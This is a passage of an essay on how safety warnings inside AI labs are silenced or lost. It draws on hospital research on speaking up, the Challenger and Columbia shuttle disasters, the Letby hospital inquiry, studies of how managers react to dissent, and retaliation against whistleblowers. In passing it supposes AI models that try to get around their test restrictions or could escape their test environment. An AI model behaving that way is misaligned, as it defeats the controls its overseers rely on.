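The engineer may also doubt their own judgement. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the launch is dangerous, the expected benefit of speaking up halves to $5,000. This doubt is partly useful to the lab because it filters out weak objections, but it also silences someone who has half of the evidence and doesn't know that a colleague has the other half.

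Real people do not do this arithmetic. Milliken and colleagues cited research showing that frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. If a 2 per cent risk feels like 6 per cent, the expected cost triples to $180,000.

In the same example, an engineer who would give up $10 million to change the launch should speak even at the original odds, and so should one whose shares have all vested and who expects to find another job easily. Managers may therefore hear mainly from the most alarmed staff and those with little to lose, and misjudge what everyone else thinks.

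### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

Much of the research on fear at work uses the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or mock a member for speaking up. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, came to the idea through an unexpected finding about drug errors in hospitals. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. But across eight units, she found more detected errors where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly.

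Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors and reports 8, while another makes 20 and reports 4. The first unit is safer, but its record shows twice as many errors.

Edmondson considered whether the better-led units had sicker patients, but the pattern held when she allowed for that. A researcher who didn't know the error rates or survey scores then spent a couple of days in each unit and found large differences in how openly nurses talked about mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes some of them. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes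 with staff. Eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson reached her explanation after seeing the data, but the observer's visits make it much more convincing.

A lab director can easily make the same mistake by counting safety concerns by team and deciding that the team with the most concerns has the worst problems. That team may really have the worst problems, or its members may only feel freer to mention them. To find out, the lab needs an independent measure, such as an outside check of each team's test records.

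Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were "very much a local phenomenon", varying between small work groups within the same hospital. If labs are similar, one researcher may have a manager who welcomes objections while another, under the same company policy, has learned to say nothing. Senior executives may not know which teams discourage objections.

### Status and the leader's manner

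People with less status tend to feel less safe speaking up. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units, where physicians rank above nurses, and nurses above respiratory therapists. As predicted, people in higher-status professions felt safer, though the size of the gap varied by unit.

The gap depended partly on what Nembhard and Edmondson called leader inclusiveness, meaning what a leader says and does to invite other people's contributions and show appreciation for them. Staff felt safer under inclusive leaders, and status made less difference to how safe they felt. Units with more psychological safety also engaged more in efforts to improve care. These findings come from surveys at hospitals already running improvement projects, so they can't show that inclusive leaders made staff feel safer. Staff who feel safe for other reasons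 may describe their leaders more kindly. Carnegie Mellon University's account of a 2021 study of 12 intensive care units also gives leader inclusiveness a key role.

The rank of the person being criticized also matters. Hospital residents, who are doctors still in training, were much less likely to speak up about unprofessional behavior by a senior physician than by a nurse or a peer, according to a survey Murphy described in *To err is human. To speak up?* for the American Medical Association. A lab that judged its openness by how freely junior researchers criticize each other could miss their reluctance to criticize senior colleagues.

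An experiment can isolate the effect of a leader's manner on a team. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, Salazar and colleagues (2014) taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each assist at a simulated operation. The surgeon told a randomly chosen half things like "Your opinion is important." The others heard "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon otherwise behaved the same with everyone, and eventually told each student to cut without burning first.

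Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 (82 per cent) did so, compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) in the discouraged group. A few sentences from the surgeon caused this difference among students with similar training and personality scores.

The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from discouragement. A director who is just busy and distant might get results anywhere between the two. The surgeon's mistake was also unusually clear, since the students had just learned the correct order. Someone who doubts a model's safety rarely has evidence that clear, so a discouraging remark is probably more likely to silence them.

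### Training the speaker

Organizations often respond to silence by teaching people to speak up, which is easier than changing their bosses. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) tested this approach in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, with 71 practicing anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. In the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist each did something that called for an objection. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three situations.

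The trial's groups were so small that it could have missed a modest effect, and the workshop lasted only 50 minutes. But the anesthesiologists' explanations suggest why it achieved so little. The hurdle they mentioned most was uncertainty about whether there was a problem. Others were respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. Practice in speaking up doesn't help an anesthesiologist tell whether the surgeon is wrong, or make the surgeon less likely to be angry. A second opinion was among the things that helped, and a lab could offer that quite cheaply by giving worried researchers someone knowledgeable to talk to before they decide whether to object.

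Training does sometimes work. The review of hospital research mentioned earlier includes two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after an intervention, and three in which more participants said they felt able to. Newcomers may not know what to say or whether they are allowed to say it, and a course can teach them both. Raemer and colleagues' subjects were qualified doctors, who presumably knew this already. Most researchers at an AI lab are probably more like those doctors than like interns, at least in knowing how to explain a technical objection.

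### Training everyone together

The US Veterans Health Administration trained whole surgical teams to challenge each other over safety risks. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) describes the program. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians could attend together. The hospitals also had to introduce checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and the trainers coached them by telephone for a year.

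Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet received it, using records of 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In the others they fell by 7 per cent, from 15 to 14, which could have been due to chance. Among hospitals matched on similar characteristics, the decline was about 50 per cent greater with training. Each additional three months in the program was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

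Unlike most research on speaking up, this study counted deaths rather than opinions. But the hospitals were not assigned at random, since regional directors stated their preferred training dates, based partly on how ready their hospitals were. The trained hospitals also started with more deaths than the others and ended at the same level, so they may just have had more room to improve. And nobody can tell how much of the gain came from people speaking up rather than from the checklists, which could catch a missing antibiotic even if everyone stayed silent.

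A study of briefings during operations, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, looked at speech more directly by comparing staff ratings before and after surgical teams introduced structured briefings. Scrub technicians, anesthesia staff, and circulating nurses and assistants found it easier to speak up afterwards. Surgical residents did not, but their ratings had been high from the start. Anesthesia and circulating staff also found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when an unspoken worry can presumably do the most harm, as it might during a rushed launch at a lab.

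### Changing what managers do

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a field experiment that tested a small intervention at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. Over six weeks in 2021, the company emailed some managers to encourage regular one-to-one meetings with each member of their team. In a random third of teams, a one-page guide told managers to ask about each person's needs and aspirations. In another third, the guide told managers to ask what was getting in the way of the person's work. The remaining managers heard only that a study of meetings was under way.

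The most recent analysis, in Fernández Castro's *Managing Culture* (2025), covers 544 teams with 4,349 employees. Asking about individual needs raised psychological safety within the team by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 83. Asking about obstacles to work had roughly half that effect, too small to distinguish from zero. The gain from asking about needs was much larger among the third of teams that had felt least safe at the start (4.4 points in the 2022 version of the analysis).

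An increase of 2 per cent is small, but managers only got a few emails that they were free to ignore, and not all of them will have followed the advice. Perhaps surprisingly, asking about someone's aspirations helped more than asking about their work. Fernández Castro interprets this to mean that people need some basic rapport with their manager before a conversation about tasks can make them feel safer. Asking about tasks worked well in teams that started at a middling level.

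The company also asked employees, in a survey about the organization as a whole, whether they felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. Neither kind of meeting improved the answers, and for a lab this may be the more important result. A good manager can apparently make a team feel safe without making its members feel safe anywhere else. An engineer on such a team might tell the manager that a test was inadequate, but not the executive who sets the release date.

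The Sandoz experiment changed only the managers, Neily and colleagues' program trained everybody, and Raemer and colleagues' workshop trained only the people who were supposed to speak. These studies measured different things, and none compared the approaches directly. Still, training only the junior person looks like the weakest choice because it doesn't change how the boss reacts, and Salazar and colleagues showed how much a boss's manner can matter. A lab with time to train only one group should probably choose its research directors.

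Encouragement could also backfire. A director who has learned to say "your opinion is important" may get more objections, but if nothing comes of them, staff will learn that objecting is futile. The students in Salazar and colleagues' study each joined the surgeon for only one operation, too short a time to find out whether the surgeon's encouragement was sincere.

### What people say they would do

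Much of this research relies on what people say they feel or would do, which is a poor guide to how they behave. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 oncology nurses and doctors written descriptions of colleagues' errors and rule-breaking. Depending on the details, between 74 and 96 per cent said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription. Respondents risked nothing by saying this, but those without management duties still found the decision harder and felt more uncomfortable about it.

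People seem less willing to speak up when asked what they have done rather than what they would do. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* reports a survey of healthcare students in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, about 88 per cent had had a concern about patient safety in the previous month, and more than a third had kept silent in a risky situation. The two surveys covered different people and used different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how often people fail to act on their intentions. People may also forget the times they kept silent, or prefer not to admit them.

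General ratings of openness tend to be high. Sandoz employees gave their teams about 83 out of 100, and the surgical staff rated the ease of speaking up at around 6 out of 7. A lab's executives could see scores like these in an annual survey and still not know whether anyone had kept quiet about a dangerous model. They would learn more by asking staff whether they had a safety concern in the past year, whether they raised it and, if not, what stopped them.

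In simulations, researchers can watch what people do instead of relying on self-reports. But the patient is not real, and the person who objects faces few real consequences. Salazar and colleagues' students, for example, did not risk losing unvested shares by objecting. Simulations can show that a boss's manner affects whether people speak up when they have little to lose, but not how much protection they would need if their careers were at stake.

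### Software engineers and lab staff

Evidence from technology companies is thinner. Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023) studied what ethical concerns software engineers have and what they feel they can do about them. The paper's title, *It's about power*, fits with research on silence in other occupations. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries that people who feel powerless at work are more likely to keep quiet (NYU Stern, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*). The effect was considerably weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input, according to *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, IEDP's summary of the same research.

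AI researchers can find other work easily, which should make them less afraid to speak up. But they may still think objecting is futile, because being able to leave does not give them the power to change a launch. Some may decide that resigning is a better use of their time than arguing.

A survey of lab staff would help settle this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous one. It covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them, which channels they could use and how their companies evaluate concerns. Employees can also book an interview. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report on the results.

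Frightened people are hard to survey. AIWI can't ask for proof of employment without losing the people it most wants to hear from, so it relies on how it recruits respondents, small questions that only an insider would know how to answer, and a later check for contradictory responses. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to screen out impostors. The two statements may be reconcilable, but a nervous employee who reads them could easily abandon the survey.

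The people who respond to a whistleblowers' organization won't be a representative sample of lab employees. Those with a grievance are more likely to respond, which would make labs look worse than they are, while the most fearful may not respond at all, which would make labs look better. The answers could still reveal obstacles that nobody had thought of, but they won't give a reliable estimate of the percentage of staff who have kept quiet. A lab could get a better estimate by letting an independent body survey a random sample of its employees and keep the individual answers from management.

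Staff have to judge the risk of speaking out from the cases they hear about. AIWI followed six whistleblowers who spoke under their own names. One still works for the company where they raised concerns, three have founded organizations working on AI accountability, and one won in court but can't find work. AIWI also counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

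Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating the risk of speaking up. A researcher who raises a concern, gets a sensible answer and goes back to work does not appear in the news, so staff who rely on the news will probably think speaking up is more dangerous than it is. They may also underestimate how much objections achieve, because few outsiders hear about it when a lab quietly postpones a launch after an objection. A lab that handles criticism well could correct both impressions by telling its staff, with the critics' permission, which objections it received and what it did about them.

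## How warnings are lost on the way up

An employee who does speak up usually tells a manager, who then decides whether to pass the warning up. Suppose a warning about a model must pass through four managers to reach a lab's board, and each manager passes on 70 per cent of the warnings they hear. Of every 100 warnings, the first manager sends up 70, the second 49, the third about 34 and the fourth 24. About three-quarters of the warnings never reach the board, even though every manager passes on most of what they hear.

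If each manager passed on 80 per cent, 41 warnings would get through. Removing two of the four managers instead would let 49 through. The lab could also let staff write directly to the board. If everyone with a warning did so, and the board took in 70 per cent of these messages, 77 of the 100 warnings would reach it by one route or the other. But bypassing four managers is frightening. If only one person in ten used the direct route, the total would be 29, barely more than without it.

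These figures assume that each manager decides independently, which is unrealistic because managers in one company share deadlines and bosses. Suppose the lab is calm half the time, when each manager passes on 95 per cent of warnings, and rushing to release a model the other half, when each passes on 45 per cent. Each manager still passes on 70 per cent on average, but about 81 per cent of warnings reach the board in calm periods and about 4 per cent in rushed ones. The overall figure rises to 43 per cent, which hides how few warnings get through when the lab is rushing.

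A manager who hears that two colleagues thought a problem was minor may reasonably take that as evidence that it is. An alarming letter sent directly to the board can fail for similar reasons, because the board will probably ask the executives whether to worry.

### Silent organizations and deaf ones

An organization can miss a warning because staff keep their concerns to themselves or because the people in charge ignore or dismiss the concerns staff raise. *Deafening Silence?* (Jones and Kelly, 2014), a paper on health care, calls the first kind of organization silent and the second deaf. It argues that accounts of organizational failure put too much weight on silence, since inquiries into poor care often find that staff had spoken up.

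By their own account, the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring worked for an organization that didn't listen. Interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggested that being ignored can also lead employees to stop raising concerns. When an executive hears no warnings, the lab may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to speak or have given up trying.

### The night before the Challenger launch

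The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In a teleconference the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against the launch to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal them in time. On the coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, a lot of hot gas had leaked past an O-ring. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below that temperature.

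NASA's managers challenged the evidence. Gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights, so it was not obvious that cold was to blame. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that the data was "not totally conclusive", although it showed "things going in the wrong direction". He said NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for more data showing that temperature itself made the problem worse.

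Thiokol's staff in Utah then asked to leave the call for five minutes to talk privately, and took about thirty. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, made their case again and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. A senior executive said it was time for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had opposed the launch an hour earlier, but he and three other managers now agreed to it without asking the engineers to vote.

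Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. The engineers in Utah did not say on the line that they still disagreed. McDonald kept arguing in Florida, but the NASA managers on the call treated the matter as settled and did not take it to the officials who would make the final decision. The Presidential Commission found that those officials did not know about Thiokol's original written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

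The warning about Challenger's O-rings was lost partly because Thiokol had to give NASA a single company position. Its final answer was "launch", and an official who heard only that answer could not tell that the company's O-ring specialists disagreed. An AI lab has the same problem when a safety team sends up one recommendation. Decision-makers would learn more if the recommendation also named whoever disagreed and gave their reasons.

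Better analysis might have helped too. The engineers and managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, and saw no clear pattern. The Commission later included the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven with damage. The engineers had prepared their charts in a few hours, under pressure. Someone who objects to a launch at a lab may likewise have the right data but need a statistician's help for a day to analyze it.

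The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work, put less weight on failed communication. It concluded that information about the faulty joints had reached every level of shuttle management over several years, and that the underlying problem was poor technical decisions. The two explanations fit together reasonably well. The warning of 27 January didn't reach the top, but some of the managers there had already heard about the joints and kept the shuttle flying.

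### Normalization of deviance

The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and named it "normalization of deviance".

Warnings can be lost through a series of small, defensible decisions, without anyone having to decide to take a large risk. The designers of the space shuttle's boosters did not expect hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they studied it and calculated that the seal would survive considerably more. The next flight went ahead and returned safely. The engineers then treated damage within that margin as normal and used it as the baseline for judging the next, slightly worse case.

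Vaughan used this to reject the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including its rules about what to report upward. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' objection on the eve of launch sounded weak because everyone on the call, including the engineers, had spent years agreeing that the joints were safe enough.

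Vaughan's theory fits some of the people involved better than others. Boisjoly had written to Lund in July 1985 to warn that the joint could fail and kill a crew, so he at least had not come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's defenders can reply that Thiokol's engineers still approved launches after that memo. People can also easily use the theory to excuse individuals. In the private caucus, four people overrode an objection they had heard minutes before, and years of getting used to the damage do not fully explain why.

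A more practical objection is that the theory is much easier to apply after an accident. Every complicated machine behaves in ways its designers did not expect, and engineers often study an anomaly and correctly accept it. Until something breaks, the term "normalization of deviance" fits both these decisions and the disastrous ones. One way to tell them apart in advance is to ask why people accept the anomaly. Accepting it may be reasonable if they understand its cause and know how bad it can get, but the fact that it has happened before without harm is a much worse reason. A lab whose models occasionally try to get around their test restrictions, with no harm so far, should want to know which kind of reason it is relying on.

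### Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch in January and hit the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the damage and the shuttle broke up, again killing seven people.

Foam strikes had a history much like that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) noted that the design required the tank to shed no debris. Yet debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The shuttles kept landing safely even though the tank shed foam on most flights.

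Engineers saw the 2003 strike on film the day after launch, while the crew still had two weeks in orbit. They could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle. According to Spaceflight Now, the board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. The team assessing the strike made two of the requests, through different managers. The chair of the team that ran the mission tried to find out from colleagues who needed the pictures, found nobody with a formal requirement for them, and did not pursue the request.

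To get images, the engineers had to show that the damage was probably serious, which they couldn't do without images. The board observed that NASA normally expected people to prove that a flight was safe, but that these engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Boisjoly and Lund had described the same reversal to the Challenger investigators 17 years earlier.

The burden of proof decides what happens when evidence is inconclusive. If the engineers thought there was a 20 per cent chance of serious damage, they couldn't prove danger and managers couldn't prove safety, so whichever side had to prove its case would fail. Managers can't always bear the burden, because nobody could have proved any shuttle flight safe, and a lab that demanded proof of safety would never release anything. But the engineers were only asking for photographs. A fairly small chance that a concern is right should be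 enough to justify an easy check of something that might kill people, while cancelling a whole program should require stronger evidence.

Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the assessment team, drafted an email saying that the refusal to obtain images was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it because, he later told investigators, he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. In Jones and Kelly's terms, Rocha fell silent after the organization had been deaf to his team. NASA has since written a procedure for formal dissent.

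The team's technical doubts also weakened as people passed them on. Its analysts used a computer model that engineers had developed for debris hundreds of times smaller, and the result depended on several assumptions. A manager then summarized the analysis orally for the mission's leaders, telling them that there was no threat to safety and saying little about the assumptions. A warning can thus turn into reassurance on the way up, a case that the calculation with four managers leaves out. This may be worse than losing the warning, because the people at the top then believe that someone has checked.

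Columbia's managers discounted the danger partly because an experienced engineer had told them that foam could not do serious harm. His expertise was in the shuttle's tiles, but the damage was to a different material on the wing's edge. The CAIB described both managers and engineers as "clearly overconfident", relying on "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety".

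### The consultants at the Countess of Chester

Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England had a warning that was harder to give and receive than the shuttle engineers' argument about physical evidence, because they suspected a colleague. Between June 2015 and June 2016, an unusual number of babies in the neonatal unit collapsed or died. Some consultants noticed how often one nurse, Lucy Letby, had been on duty. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. She maintains her innocence, and dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence.

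A public inquiry under a senior judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall, examined how the hospital had responded, without reviewing the convictions. It published its report on 15 September 2026. AsiaOne's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026) reports that at first staff did not always raise concerns or take their suspicions to managers. By 2016 the doctors' warnings had reached senior managers, but IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Inquiry* (2026) reports that leaders missed several chances to act, including warnings before two babies died that June.

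The hospital moved Letby to administrative work in July 2016 but did not call the police until May 2017. In between, executives commissioned outside reviews of the unit. The hospital upheld a grievance Letby filed about her treatment, and executives told the consultants to apologize to her. By then managers were treating the warning partly as a dispute between employees. Tony Chambers, the chief executive at the time, denied obstructing a police investigation, but Thirlwall found that this "was precisely what he had done" for a year.

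The consultants' concerns even reached the board. In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026), Chris Ham, who has served on several National Health Service (NHS) boards, criticizes the inquiry for saying too little about this. He writes that the board held an extraordinary meeting in July 2016 and accepted what the executives had done or proposed. One non-executive director, a part-time member from outside the management, objected that Letby could endanger patients even under supervision, and took this up with the nursing director. The other members seem to have sided with the chair, who thought the executives' actions were enough.

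Ham explains that non-executive directors usually work three or four days a month, often lack clinical expertise, and depend on executives for information and advice. A direct route to the board may therefore add little if the board relies on the same executives to interpret what it hears. An AI lab's directors are likely to face a similar problem in a dispute about model evaluations. They would need their own technical adviser, or at least a meeting with the critics without executives present.

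Thirlwall's main criticism was that nobody seemed to have understood that a hospital must protect patients as soon as it suspects a member of staff of deliberate harm, and that doing so "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt" (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). Managers were waiting for certainty that only an investigation could provide, like the NASA managers who wanted proof of damage before they would look for it.

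The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for such cases. Managers would have to act at once on any concern raised in good faith, even if they do not believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record that judgement.

This rule removes most of a manager's discretion to stop a warning. It would also catch some innocent people, and a nurse removed from a ward on suspicion of murder will suffer even if an investigation clears them. The rule seems defensible because its first step is temporary and ignoring a correct warning could lead to a child's death. It would work badly for ordinary safety disagreements at a lab, where managers may hear several sincere objections to the same launch and stopping for all of them would be expensive. But a lab could adopt part of the rule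 by requiring managers who doubt a serious warning to pass it on with their doubts attached.

The British government is considering the recommendations, and police are investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers. The Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing Letby's convictions and can send them back to the appeal court. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that London's Metropolitan Police are making enquiries for the commission, and are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence.

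### Why managers resist hearing

Managers in these cases had particular reasons not to listen, such as a launch date or a hospital's reputation. Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that many managers would react similarly with less at stake.

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), management scholar Ethan Burris studied how managers judge people who bring them ideas. He distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change how an organization works, from supportive voice, which aims to preserve or strengthen what it already does. In a field study and two experiments, managers rated employees who used challenging voice as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They also saw these employees as less loyal and more threatening.

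In the field study, some challengers may have been worse at their jobs, but the experiments make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. "We should not release this model" is among the most challenging things an employee can say at a lab. Burris's results suggest that more managers would listen if the employee made the same point supportively, as a way to keep the lab's published safety commitments. But a lab that hears only tactful critics will miss some warnings from the others, which is another reason to train directors before researchers.

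Some managers resist input because they doubt their own ability. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports a field study in which managers who felt less able to do what their role demanded asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less competent as managers asked for less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up and were less willing to use the employee's idea. The paper attributes these reactions to defensiveness.

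AI labs may be prone to this problem. They have grown quickly, so some people manage large teams after only a few years of experience, and a research director may supervise specialists who know far more about a particular danger. An insecure director may feel that a specialist's explanation is a test they are failing, where a confident one could admit to not following it and ask to be shown. But confidence alone doesn't solve the problem, since the CAIB blamed overconfidence.

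It also matters whom employees tell. Detert, Burris, Harrison and Martin (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better where people brought more of their ideas and concerns to the unit's leader, whether they worked in that unit or another. Units performed worse where people mostly told coworkers with little power to change anything.

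Complaining to coworkers may harm a unit by spreading frustration, but people in a badly run unit also have more to complain about. Measuring performance after measuring how much employees speak up doesn't fully rule out that second explanation. Either way, the amount of criticism in a workplace is a poor sign of how much reaches anyone who can use it. Employees could fill a lab's chat channels with worries about a model without the person who sets the release date hearing any of them.

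### The warnings that were wrong

Challenger, Columbia and the Countess of Chester are famous because disaster followed the warnings. Nobody holds an inquiry into a warning about a disaster that never happened, so inquiries can't show how many warnings managers were right to ignore, or whether the managers who got it wrong had been using a sensible rule.

Suppose that at one lab, as in the earlier example, one objection in twenty is correct, so 100 objections include 5 correct ones and 95 mistaken ones. Four competent managers review each objection in turn, and each passes on 90 per cent of the correct objections and 50 per cent of the mistaken ones. About 3 correct and 6 mistaken objections reach the executives, so a third of the objections they hear are right. The managers have stopped about 89 false alarms and 2 correct warnings. If one of those 2 warnings was about a problem that leads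 to a catastrophe, an inquiry will study how that warning was lost but will not see the 89 false alarms.

Filtering is therefore part of a manager's job, and a lab that sent everything to the top would overwhelm the people there. Whether losing the 2 warnings is acceptable depends on how bad the consequences could be. The filter would be well worth having if the warnings concerned a clumsy chatbot, but probably not if they concerned a model that could escape its test environment.

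Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge a decision. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out makes people think the outcome was more predictable. This may partly explain why the Presidential Commission was confident that better-informed officials would have stopped the Challenger launch, since everyone it questioned knew that the shuttle had exploded. Before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003, foam had fallen on more than 80 per cent of the shuttle flights with usable images, so anyone who said that foam would destroy a shuttle had seemed wrong dozens of times.

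This objection weakens some findings more than others. The officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it, and that would have been a fault even if the launch had gone well. Columbia's engineers needed images of the wing to show that they needed images, which would have been just as illogical if the wing had been intact. The objection is much stronger against claims about what would have happened if people had listened.

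In the Letby case, the patient-safety website pslhub reported that Thirlwall had expected to find "a total failure of safeguarding at every level" whatever happened to the convictions. That is a reasonable judgement about process, since the hospital had a serious suspicion and no proper way to handle it. But Thirlwall also concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies and prevented some attacks, which depends on Letby being guilty. If a court cleared her, the consultants would still have been right to want an investigation, even though they were wrong about the cause of the deaths.

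Organizations can reduce the bias by investigating missions that ended safely. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner. The spacecraft developed faults, and its two astronauts stayed on the International Space Station for months before returning unharmed. NASA nevertheless put the flight in the same category of mishap as Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership". The investigation also found communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission, according to Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026). These findings are more about how people at NASA worked together than about any single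 rejected warning, but they suggest that the agency still had trouble with communication 23 years after Columbia.

Each year, a lab could take a random sample of objections, including ones that managers had rejected, and ask reviewers to judge them by what people knew at the time. The reviewers would see mistaken warnings as well as correct ones, so they could estimate how often managers were right to reject a warning.

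## Protection from punishment: contracts, pay and law

A manager who rightly rejects a warning can still do damage by punishing the person who raised it, because colleagues will notice. Dismissal is the most obvious punishment. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies which kinds of retaliation their policies prohibit. Its list also included bad performance reviews, pay cuts, exclusion from meetings, harassment, lawsuits and blacklisting across the industry.

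Much of a lab researcher's pay comes in shares that vest over several years, meaning the employee gradually earns the right to keep them. Anyone who loses their job before then normally forfeits their unvested shares. Vested shares are safer, but while a lab is private, its staff can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so the lab can hurt a former employee just by excluding them from one.

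Some employees risk more than others by criticizing their lab. A researcher on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after dismissal to find a new employer, change immigration status or leave the country. In many San Francisco Bay Area couples, both partners work in AI, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, so a critic may also worry about a partner's job.

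Companies can also threaten to sue. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI was comfortable with its legal position, but an employee with no lawyer might well have given up.

### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of how often people are punished for reporting wrongdoing vary widely. Whistling While They Work, an Australian research project, surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies in the 2000s. Among those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest, 22 per cent said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result. The survey went only to people who still worked for the agencies, so it missed anyone who had lost their job for reporting. Public servants are also harder to dismiss than most lab employees.

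The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, surveys US workers and asks those who have reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. The share who said yes rose from 21 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have become almost four times as common in seven years. Changes in who answered, or in what they counted as retaliation, may explain much of the rise.

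In a 2005 meta-analysis of 26 samples (18,781 people), the psychologists Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran examined which factors correlate with retaliation against whistleblowers. They did not estimate how common retaliation is. They concluded that the whistleblower's circumstances, such as support from superiors, probably predict retaliation best. That fits the hospital research, in which the local manager mattered a great deal.

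None of these figures comes from an AI lab, and all concern wrongdoing. Someone who disagrees about a risk might provoke less anger than someone who accuses a colleague of fraud, or might find it harder to get support.

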